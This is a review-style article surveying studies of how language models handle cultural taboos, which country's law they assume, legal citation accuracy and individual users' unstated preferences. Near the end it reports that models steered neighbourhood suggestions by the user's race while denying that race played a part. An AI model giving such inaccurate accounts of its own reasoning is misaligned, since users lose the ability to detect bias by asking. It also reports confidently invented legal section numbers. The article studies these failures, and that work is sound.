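Searching the web lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points. One Kenyan riddle asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that search may strengthen such familiar associations, so that a model overlooks the word "home".

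### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

The riddles and the taarof scenarios make the local convention central to the task, but in everyday use, a person who doesn't know about a taboo won't ask about it. Someone planning a dinner in Paris might ask for help with the menu and timing, and mention in passing that they will bring the hostess chrysanthemums, which are associated with death in France.

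*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,000 such requests, 100 for each of ten countries, with the sensitive detail buried in a larger task. The requests cover gifts, food, funerals, public behaviour, forms of address and local laws that a visitor could break by accident. In one Turkish example, the speaker plans to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. To pass, a model had to show in some way that it had noticed the problem.

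Ten large models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when the researchers asked about the sensitive details in short, direct questions. The average fell to 49.9% when the same details were part of a longer request, and every model did worse. In many cases, then, a model that could have warned the guest about chrysanthemums planned the menu without mentioning them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 76.1% of the hidden problems and Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 72.7%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick noticed only 11.5%. On average, the models noticed the most problems in American requests, at 69.5%, and the fewest in Indian and Turkish ones, at under 40%. Each country had one main language in the test, so a low score for India could reflect weak Hindi as well as weak knowledge of India. In a further comparison, the models did better in English than in the local language for countries with non-European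 languages, and worse for countries with European ones. The large improvement from using Persian in the taarof scenarios may therefore not apply to other customs.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country. A government or company therefore can't assume that a model trained on its language will recognise local taboos. Many of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so their low scores don't show that local training is useless.

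Work on general safety may not make a model more sensitive to local norms. Choi and colleagues compared the cultural scores with how often each model gave in to attempts to obtain harmful help. Across all ten models, those that gave in less often tended to notice more taboos (correlation −0.74). But three open-weight models, which varied greatly in how often they gave in, accounted for much of this correlation. Among the other seven, it was only −0.27, which could easily be due to chance.

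Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between resisting harmful requests and noticing cultural problems. Still, xAI's Grok 4.20 resisted most attempts to obtain harmful help but noticed only 25.4% of the cultural problems. A good safety score is therefore a poor reason to expect that a model will warn someone about a cultural problem, and the researchers recommend reporting the two scores separately.

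An important weakness of the cultural score is that every request contains a taboo, so a model that added a warning about local customs to everything it wrote would do very well. In real use, most dinner plans break no taboo, and people would soon stop reading the warnings. A fairer test would include harmless requests and penalise false alarms, as TaarofBench includes scenarios where taarof is out of place.

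### How the tests decide what is right

A test can show that a model has misread a norm only if the test's standard for the right answer is sound. The five standards differ considerably.

| Test | Basis for the right answer | Who or what judged the answers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPRI | The unit normally used in the country | A program that searched for the unit | Mostly small and medium-sized models from 2024 to 2026 |
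| *The Culture Within* | One published guide to national customs | Two AI models; three people checked a sample | Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters |
| TaarofBench | Academic and cultural sources, reviewed by five native speakers | GPT-4; the researchers checked 50 answers | Five models from 2024 |
| CulturalRiddles | The author's answer, plus alternatives that native speakers accept | Native speakers for 59% of answers; rules and two AI models for most of the rest | 28 configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
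| XL-SafetyBench, cultural part | Taboos selected by two native speakers per country | GPT-5.2; people in seven countries checked a sample | Ten large models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, and 27 local ones |

CAPRI and CulturalRiddles come closest to having one right answer. French thermometers, for example, use Celsius. But deciding what counts as correct still takes care. Miao and colleagues left out British distances and room sizes because people in the UK use both metric and imperial units. For the riddles, a program that accepted only the author's exact wording would have rejected about 47% of the answers that reviewers eventually accepted.

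The other three tests rely on what experts or native speakers agree is customary, so a model can lose points for a view held by a sizable minority. The standard is weakest in *The Culture Within*, where an AI model turned a single guide's descriptions into thousands of scenarios. It is probably strongest in TaarofBench, because native speakers also took the test and their score of 81.8% shows how much disagreement to expect. XL-SafetyBench used two reviewers per country, who can confirm that a taboo exists but not how many of their compatriots care about it. All 20 reviewers had a university degree, so they may not represent people with less education.

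In most of these tests, the AI judges compared an answer with a written standard and did not have to know the custom, which makes relying on them less of a concern. People agreed with the judges on about 86% of sampled labels in Arif and colleagues' study, 88% for XL-SafetyBench's cultural requests and 94% for taarof. The judges had more trouble with unexpected correct answers. In CulturalRiddles, each of the two AI judges rejected more than a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the author's, which penalises models for knowing a local alternative.

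The tests also measure "knowing" in different ways. In CAPRI it means naming the user's country, in *The Culture Within* choosing the right option, and in XL-SafetyBench recognising a taboo in a direct question. The sizes of the gaps are therefore not comparable. But in all three, models did worse when they had to use the information in their own answers than when researchers asked for it more directly. Since the tests use different tasks, judges and models, a flaw in one standard is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

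The remedy may also differ. Telling a model to identify the user's country before answering worked well for units, where the country almost determines the answer. In the chrysanthemum example, the model already has the country but must also recognize that the flowers could be inappropriate, and a country has far more customs to consider than units of length.

The scores are likely to become outdated quickly. The five models in the taarof test are two years old, and developers have since released successors to the leading models in the other tests. Nguyen and colleagues also turned their riddles into crosswords, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3% of the answers correctly. A crossword gives the length of each answer and some of its letters, which a person asking about local customs can't provide. The result suggests that the newest models know many more of the answers, but it doesn't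 show that they would offer the right one unprompted.

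## Audits of which country's law a model assumes

Once we know which country's rules apply, we can usually look up the answer to a question about taxes or sick pay. Researchers can therefore test which country a model assumes separately from its knowledge of the law, by leaving the country out of the question and seeing whose rules the model uses. Wang and Suresh did this in English and Chinese in 2026.

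### Sixty questions with no country

Wang and Suresh chose 60 topics that people ask governments about, including income tax, pensions, data protection and complaints about public services. They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies and reduced each topic to a short phrase, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". A bilingual researcher then wrote a Chinese version of each phrase.

The researchers put every question to four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered with no system prompt, with one telling it to be helpful, direct and concise, and with one telling it to "give only one answer". A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and labelled each by the country whose rules it mainly used. The researchers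 didn't use an AI judge because it might have shared the models' defaults.

One of the questions was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". The labels would apply to possible answers as follows.

| What the answer contains | Label |
|---|---|
| Only American rules, with or without naming the country | US |
| Only Chinese rules | China |
| Only German rules | Other |
| A comparison of American, German and Chinese rules | Multiple |
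| A general statement that such schemes replace part of a worker's lost wages | Generic |
| A refusal or something off the subject | None |

The audit has no label for answers that include a question about where the user lives, so it doesn't measure how often models gave them. The "US" label also covers both answers that open with "In the United States" and answers that indicate the country only by naming an agency. The second kind is much more likely to mislead someone in Germany.

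### What the models assumed

The table gives the percentage of answers with each label under two of the three conditions. Results with the "helpful" prompt were broadly similar to those with no system prompt.

| System prompt | Models | Question in | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
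| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

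The language of the question affected which country's rules a model used much more than the developer's nationality did. American models almost never used American rules when answering in Chinese, and Chinese models rarely used Chinese rules when answering in English.

When told to give only one answer, the seven models together used American rules for 74.5% of the English questions and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. With no system prompt, the figures were about 24% and 51%. Without the instruction, the models had mostly answered the English questions with comparisons and general statements, which they largely dropped when they could give only one answer. The "helpful" prompt, which asked them to be concise, had no such effect. A company that tells its chatbot to give a single answer could therefore unintentionally make it assume a country more often.

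Wang and Suresh treat the third prompt as a test of which country a model picks under pressure. This works well in English but less well in Chinese. For the Chinese models, the share of Chinese questions answered with a single country's rules fell from 63.4% to 52.8%, while the share answered with general statements rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. A general statement satisfies the prompt because the single answer it requires doesn't have to be about a single country.

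### Measuring the effect of language

To summarise the pattern, Wang and Suresh calculate a language gap for each country. For China it is

gap = share of Chinese questions answered with Chinese rules − share of English questions answered with Chinese rules.

For the Chinese models with no system prompt, this gap is 61.7 − 7.8 = 53.9 percentage points. The American gap is the share for English questions minus the share for Chinese ones. For the same models, it is 16.1 − 1.1 = 15 points.

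The researchers estimated the uncertainty by recalculating each gap 5,000 times with random selections of the models and questions. The middle 95% of results for the 53.9-point gap ran from 42.2 to 66.1. For the American models, the Chinese gap was 42.5 points with a range of 17.1 to 65.0, so its size is quite uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because both gaps were above zero in all seven models under all three system prompts.

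A language gap measures how much the language of a question changes the answer, not how strong the model's default is. A model that used Chinese rules for 90% of questions in both languages would have a strong default but a gap of zero.

The gap also isn't an error rate, because no real user asked the questions, and whether Chinese rules are correct depends on where the user is. The Chinese questions used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, so assuming Chinese law would suit most people who write that way, but it would give a Chinese engineer in Munich the wrong country's rules.

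Several other features of the audit limit what it can show about ordinary use. "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" reads like an encyclopedia title, which may lead a model to give a general overview. Someone who has just lost a job is more likely to ask "How long can I claim?" and might mention a city or an employer. The companies that run the models may also add hidden instructions about location. A second person labelled only 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 of them. That is good agreement for six labels (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but it leaves some doubt about borderline cases. The researchers also didn't measure whether users were harmed.

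### Other languages

English and Chinese are unusual because one very large country dominates the online text in each language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with 44 questions on topics such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the first president. They collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of country and language.

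The American answer appeared in 50% of replies to questions in languages other than English. It should have appeared in about 26%, since some other countries share it. For example, Indonesia and the United States both have a drinking age of 21 in the researchers' data.

The two studies count American answers differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and Suresh, whose Chinese questions almost never drew American rules. Mor-Lan and colleagues count any reply that includes the American answer. In the most common case, 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Wang and Suresh would label such a reply "Multiple". The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of replies, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

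When several countries shared a language, the models favoured the more populous ones. Replies in Spanish gave the answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than an even spread would, and those for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. A Honduran who writes in Spanish may therefore get another country's answer even if the model never mentions the United States.

### Possible causes

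Wang and Suresh suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that training text and feedback from American staff may both contribute to these defaults. In English text, a phrase like "labor union" may often appear near the names of American agencies, while Chinese legal terms may appear mostly near the names of mainland Chinese institutions.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. In every model family, the American answer became more common after that training. But the trained models also listed more countries per reply, and the American answer increased most in the models whose lists grew most (correlation 0.95). The training may mainly have taught models to offer several answers, usually including the American one, rather than to assume that everyone is American.

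Wang and Suresh also acknowledge that the translations may have contributed to the gap. The Chinese version of their question about administrative appeals uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law. A model that answers with Chinese rules is responding to a cue that is much weaker in the English question. A few such terms couldn't explain a 54-point gap, but they might have enlarged it.

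### Getting the right country's law wrong

Choosing the wrong jurisdiction is a different mistake from misstating the law of the right one. Suppose a tenant in Sydney asks when the landlord must return a deposit. If the model gives Californian rules, the tenant can correct it by adding "I live in Sydney", but that won't help if the model already has the tenant's location and gets the local rule wrong.

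Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, removed the first mistake as far as possible by naming the city. They rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit as short scenarios about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each one took place in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Each model responded ten times to each scenario, and the researchers kept its most frequent response. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, compared the resulting 900 summaries with the laws.

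| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

A minor error might be a correct summary with a slightly wrong subsection number. In one major error, a model cited a section about prisoners' applications over parole to support its claim that a court in Sydney could issue an arrest warrant for a defendant who fails to appear. Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that didn't exist. Usually the law was real, and the model had made up the section number or its contents. A tenant would find this harder to catch than an imaginary statute, because searching for the law's name would turn up a real law.

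The lawyers checked whether the summary matched the cited provision. They did not grade the model's main answer to the user, so these figures aren't the share of users who would get bad advice. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise because models have seen less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions. The Australian results fit this explanation. The models made errors in 39% of responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across the country, but in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. The London results don't fit it well, since England and Wales have more people than California but the London responses had a higher error rate. How the law is organised may also matter. The Los Angeles responses cited 37 different laws, mostly large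 state codes, while the London responses cited 78. The researchers did not test either explanation.

An error in a Sydney summary might come from another country's law, but *Place Matters* doesn't record how often that happened. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, looked for this kind of error. She asked three free models which article of a named law covered a given matter, using the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart. The models named the right article 94–100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7–40% for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. The language of a question can therefore strongly influence which country's law a model applies, but have little effect on how accurately it cites a law that the user names.

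Some questions asked for the Saudi article on a right that exists only in the GDPR. The models often invented an article, but in 15 such responses they never used the GDPR's article number. They seem to have made up Saudi law without copying the European text. The sample is small because usage limits stopped Alrajeh from collecting about half the responses she had planned.

### Matching conclusions to countries

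In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models confuse legal systems. They applied the laws of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one case, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. German law may require a legal representative to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards.

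The benchmark has 6,149 questions of three kinds. In the first, a model chooses the right conclusion for one named place. In the second, it chooses the option that gives the right conclusions for all three places. In the third, it matches each place to a conclusion from a pool.

| Model | One named place | Correct set of three | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
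| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can have learned the rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system. The second task may hide this error because a model can reject an option after finding one wrong conclusion, while in the third task it has to place every conclusion itself.

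The lowest scores may exaggerate the models' confusion. If GPT-5.6 had usually swapped two places and got the third right, its average score for a single place would have been about 62%. It was about 48%, so when the model failed, it usually got all three places wrong. Trouble with the answer format could produce that pattern. Before lawyers reviewed the questions, the researchers kept only those for which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model agreed on the answer and its legal sources. Ignorance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the next versions of two of those models failed more than half of the same questions. Claude's failures usually involved only one or two places, so its failure rate of 13% is probably a better guide to real confusion in a leading model.

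That selection also inflates the near-perfect scores for a named place, because it removed questions the three models disagreed on. Recognising a correct conclusion in a list is also easier than writing one. When GPT-5.6 had to cite the law behind its answers about a single place, it scored only 60% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing citations. These results are therefore compatible with the high error rates in *Place Matters*.

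A model sometimes returns to its default even after the user has named the country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate models gave American answers in a larger share of their errors. Stating the country is still worthwhile, but users can't assume that it will stop a model from answering with American law.

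### Asking, labelling and comparing

Wang and Suresh want models to treat language as only a weak sign of where a user lives. If the answer depends on the country and the user hasn't named one, they want the model to ask, state which country it is assuming, or briefly compare several. They tested none of these remedies.

A user asking about unemployment insurance can answer "Which country do you work in?" in one word, and a wrong guess could cost them a benefit, so the rule for when to ask favours asking. But models may not ask without being told to. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions of Chinese civil disputes that left out a decisive fact, such as who had paid for a house. Three models explicitly flagged a lack of information in only 4.2–7.3% of cases, and predicted the verdict outright in 34.4–41.3%.

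When Zhang and colleagues told models to ask a question if they needed to, the models tended to ask too often, and they did worse after a question that failed to recover the missing fact than after no question at all. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.43 without a question, 0.56 after a question that recovered the fact and 0.39 after one that didn't. A missing country should be easier to notice than a missing detail about a mortgage, so models might do better on Wang and Suresh's questions.

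The burden of follow-up questions may fall mainly on people who know little law. In a pilot study with 16 students, Zhang and colleagues found that those without legal training included 68.1% of the decisive facts when describing a case, compared with 86.6% for law students. A newcomer may need to answer several questions after the one about the country, some in unfamiliar terms.

Stating the assumed country takes less of the user's time. A recent immigrant to Germany may know nothing about German unemployment insurance, but if the answer begins "In the United States", they can see at once that it doesn't apply to them, though they still have to write again to get the German rules. The label has to come first, as Wang and Suresh recommend, because a user may act on the first paragraph and never reach a note at the end. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information,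 also penalises answers that apply American employment law without noting that it is specific to one country.

A comparison avoids the second message only if it includes the user's country. *Location Not Found* suggests that it often won't, since models tend to add the United States and favour populous countries. A user in Honduras could read about the rules in Spain, Mexico and the United States and still not know the Honduran one. Comparisons also take the longest to read. They make most sense when the cues point to two or three countries, as when a Chinese speaker mentions a salary in euros.

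For most questions about public rules, then, the model should ask which country the user means. If it has to answer immediately, it should start by naming the country it has assumed.

None of this prevents a model from misstating the right country's law. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much, since Alrajeh found that it reported at least 80% confidence in 91% of its invented citations. Repeating the question may work better, because in *Place Matters* the responses that models repeated most often across ten attempts tended to contain the fewest errors. Alrajeh recommends that software check every cited article against the official text before the user sees it. Both methods leave the checking to the developer rather than to a user such as a tenant in Sydney, who has already named the city and has no reason to doubt a real statute.

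## Experiments on reading one person's priorities

A model can use the fact that a tenant lives in Sydney to look up the right tenancy law, but that fact doesn't show what the tenant wants. One tenant needs the deposit back by Friday, while another would accept a month's delay in exchange for a good reference. They need different letters, even though the same law and local manners for writing to a landlord apply to both.

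A user's country can at most indicate what most people there would choose. To help users who would choose differently, a model has to give their own words more weight than the national pattern, and ask them for more information when those words aren't enough.

### The custom or the person

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a test called PACT, in which a model has to choose between following a custom and following a person's conflicting preference. They took 6,640 situations from two existing collections of customs and had GPT-4o invent a plausible reason for departing from each custom. For example, guests at a dinner in India wait for the host to begin, but one guest would like to eat while the food is hot.

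The researchers varied the age and gender of both people in each situation, and whether the person deciding came from the country where the scene takes place, a nearby country or a distant one. They gave the resulting 318,720 versions to GPT-5.4-mini and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The choice of model mattered most. In the larger part of the test, Llama followed the preference in 34.2% of cases and Mistral in 0.8%. Borah and colleagues put the effect of country on the models' choices at 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Llama allowed the most personal freedom in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and the least in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some difference between countries is reasonable, since people enforce customs more strictly in some places than in others. But PACT doesn't measure that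 strictness, so Llama's ranking could equally reflect stereotypes.

The strength of the preference made almost no difference. On average, the models followed 24.4% of preferences based on minor convenience and 23.5% of those based on weightier concerns such as health, safety or privacy. In a smaller set of runs, larger models chose the custom about three times in four even when both people would rather skip it.

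PACT allows only two answers, while a good adviser might suggest a third, such as correcting the colleague privately. The small models were also sensitive to layout. In a separate check, OLMo followed the custom 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. PACT randomised the order in its main test to keep this effect from skewing the averages, but a single answer from such a model is still weak evidence of how it weighs customs against preferences.

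### What people in five countries chose

Borah and colleagues presented 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

| Participants' country | Would follow their own preference | Think most people would accept that |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
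| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| UK | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| US | 22.9% | 26.8% |

The American participants were the least likely to put their own preference first, although researchers often describe Americans as highly individualist. They also followed customs somewhat more often than they thought others would require. A person may help clear the table out of kindness, even if nobody expects it.

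Participants agreed less about scenarios set in their own country (about 80%) than about scenarios set elsewhere (88–91%). The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who picked the more popular option in each scenario, so a split of 14 to 6 counts as 70%. Even someone who always predicted the majority's choice would therefore have misjudged about one in five participants in the home-country scenarios. Small groups tend to look more united than they are, so the true share of people misjudged may be higher.

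The models were least willing to let people depart from the customs of their own country, and more lenient with foreigners. The human participants showed the opposite pattern, saying they would follow the custom in 66% of scenes at home, 74.5% in nearby countries and 79.3% in distant ones. People may feel free to bend rules they grew up with but be careful as guests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios differ, but it suggests that models may be strictest with the users who know best when a custom is optional.

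Finally, the researchers tested whether models could tell a contested custom from a settled one. They had each model answer as 20 people of different countries, ages and genders, and compared how divided its answers were with how divided the human answers were. The highest correlation was 0.24, from GPT-5.4-mini, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

That figure partly reflects the method. Two Indian women of the same age may disagree because one has a stomach complaint or a relaxed family, and the descriptions given to the models didn't include such details. Still, the models could easily present a disputed custom as a settled one. Adding the participant's country, age and gender to the prompt didn't reliably help. It brought Qwen and OLMo closer to the human rates but moved DeepSeek further from them.

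### How missing context changes the better answer

In PACT, the prompt includes the user's preference. Most users leave theirs out, which makes it hard to judge confidently which of two answers is better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits many people, but not someone with high blood pressure.

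The researchers collected 3,580 requests from five benchmarks, and three AI models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For each of these, they generated follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Evaluators then compared pairs of responses under three conditions: no context, context for the evaluators only, and context for both the evaluators and the models writing the responses.

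| Who judged, and what context they had | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| People, no context | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| People, context for evaluators only | 40.9% | 50.5% |
| People, context for evaluators and models | 52.8% | 33.0% |
| AI judges, no context | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| AI judges, context for evaluators only | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| AI judges, context for evaluators and models | 68.1% | 31.8% |

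The AI judges reversed their ranking of the original answers once they had context about a particular user. The human evaluators barely changed their judgments of those answers, and switched to GPT-4o only when the models had the context too, which suggests that GPT-4o was better at using it. A comparison without context can therefore favour the model that writes the better general answer over the one that would help a particular person more. The human results come from only 100 requests for each pair of models, and developers have since replaced both GPT-4o and the model it was compared with.

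Context also raised agreement among the evaluators by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. When they had context, they judged answers less on style and more on relevance and completeness.

Malaviya and colleagues used the same method to find out whom GPT-4o's answers suited when it had no context. An AI judge rated the answers most relevant for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings supported the results for age (correlation 0.65) and culture (0.53) much more strongly than the result for income (0.28).

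Missing context also lowers scores on factual tests. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) estimates that between 16% and just over half of the questions in several common benchmarks are underspecified. When the researchers rewrote such questions to include the missing details, models answered more of them correctly, so some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are failures to guess what the question meant.

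### Whether models ask

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models learn about a user's preferences by asking questions while planning a trip. GPT-4o plays a traveller who starts with a bare request, such as for a flight and a hotel, and has up to a dozen unstated preferences. If the model asks about the right subject, the traveller hints at one of them. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. If the model makes no progress for several turns, the traveller volunteers a preference.

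The model searches a list of options and recommends one for each part of the trip. A recommendation scores 1 if it is the best option, 0.8 if it meets every preference but isn't the best, and 0 otherwise. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking, 26.3% of them. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.33, after uncovering 24.1%. Across all models, most messages to the traveller drew out no preference.

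Scores rose sharply when the models could recommend several options and only the best one counted. GPT-4o scored 0.71 after uncovering just 13.1% of the preferences by asking, while Claude uncovered 30.7% and scored 0.61. A varied list can therefore make up for poor questions, as long as the traveller can recognise the right option. Recognising it is easier with departure times than with notice periods or local customs.

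UserBench probably makes models look less helpful than they would be with real people, since few travellers withhold a dozen preferences and then only hint at them when asked. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the leading ones have successors, so the 26.3% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One question was when a season of *MasterChef Junior* starts, which depends on whether the viewer is in the US or the UK. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of ambiguous cases. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even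 less often.

Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages models from asking questions because human raters reward answers that seem useful. But their experiment probably exaggerates the gap between noticing ambiguity and acting on it. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at spotting ambiguity came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. The experiment also used trivia questions, which invite quick answers more than requests for advice do.

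The older finding that models hardly ever ask questions no longer holds for every leading system, at least when developers give it a tool for asking. *LHAW* (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and gave them a way to question a simulated user. An AI judge looked for faults in the questions. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of such trials.

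A model that asks more often doesn't necessarily ask good questions. In *LHAW*, the most common fault was packing several questions into one. Across all models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of the trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

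Telling a model to ask when necessary does not work reliably. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do this either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They propose rewarding a model in training for questions whose replies make the correct answer more probable. This works only if there is a correct answer to compare with, and often there isn't one when the answer depends on a user's priorities.

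Users also have to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 underspecified software tasks, treats this as a separate requirement from whether the information would help. For example, a passenger with a walking stick can easily say whether changing trains is a problem, but may have no idea how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid one change.

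### Guessing from who the user seems to be

A model may guess what users want from who they appear to be, instead of asking them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models. The imaginary users wanted suggestions of American universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some prompts contained no sign of the user's race. Others hinted at it through dialect or a reference to something associated with one group, such as a charity that mainly serves Black communities. The rest stated it, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black".

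The researchers looked up what share of each suggested place's population belonged to the user's own group, then averaged the shares. Three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 30% Black would give a Black user an average of 20%. After each set of suggestions, they asked the model whether race had influenced its choices. The table shows the averages for Black users looking for a neighbourhood.

| Model | No sign of race in the prompt | Model denied that race played a part | Model said that race played a part |
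|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

A user who states their race and asks the model to keep it in mind may well want it to affect the suggestions. The middle column is more troubling, because there the suggestions had moved towards the user's own group and the model said that race had not influenced them. These are averages over many requests, so a single denial could still be accurate, but a user who suspects stereotyping can't confirm it or rule it out by asking the model.

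Even a user who wanted race to count might get poor suggestions. For users who said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contain only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The models also gave different groups different reasons when only the dialect changed. They stressed part-time work to Black applicants and lenient admissions to Hispanic ones, although all the applicants had described the same worry about cost.

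With every sign of race removed, the suggestions closely resembled those for White users and so were not neutral. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the suggested neighbourhoods were on average 42.6% White without any sign of race and 42.4% White when a White user's race was present but the model denied using it. White users lost nothing by leaving out their race, while others had to mention theirs to get suggestions that took it into account. This evidence covers only American racial groups and models from 2024.

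A name can have a similar effect even when the user doesn't intend it as a hint. A chatbot may learn the name from a CV or have it stored from an earlier conversation. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that when a prompt contains a name, models' answers reflect significant assumptions about the user's culture. A name may come from a spouse, a grandparent's country or a film the parents liked, so a model that infers culture from a name will often be wrong.

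Results for one kind of hint may not apply to another, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. Consistent with this, Kantharuban and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on which places the models suggested, references to associated groups or activities had more, and a direct statement had by far the most. A model that passes a test based on names could still stereotype someone who mentions a place of worship.

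### Too little adaptation and too much

Suppose Sunita Rao, an accountant in Mumbai, notices in a team meeting that a senior colleague's slide understates a client's tax bill. She asks a chatbot how to raise the error. She doesn't mention that the slides go to the client at five o'clock, or that she wants the client to get the right figure without embarrassing her colleague.

A model that ignores her context might tell her to speak up at once because good teams welcome correction, but that would embarrass a man whose support she needs. A model that reads too much into her name and city might assume that Indians defer to seniority and suggest raising the error gently over lunch next week, but then the client would get the wrong figure. A private message sent straight away, with the correct number and its source, would serve both of her aims.

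More information about India would not lead the model to that message. Suppose, generously, that 80% of people in her position would put tact before speed. With the illustrative losses used earlier for notice periods, 10 units for a wrong answer and 1 for a question, guessing that she puts tact first has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is more than the loss from asking, so the model should ask. Her name alone is even weaker evidence. If it makes an Indian workplace 90% likely, and people elsewhere are evenly split, the probability that she puts tact first is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

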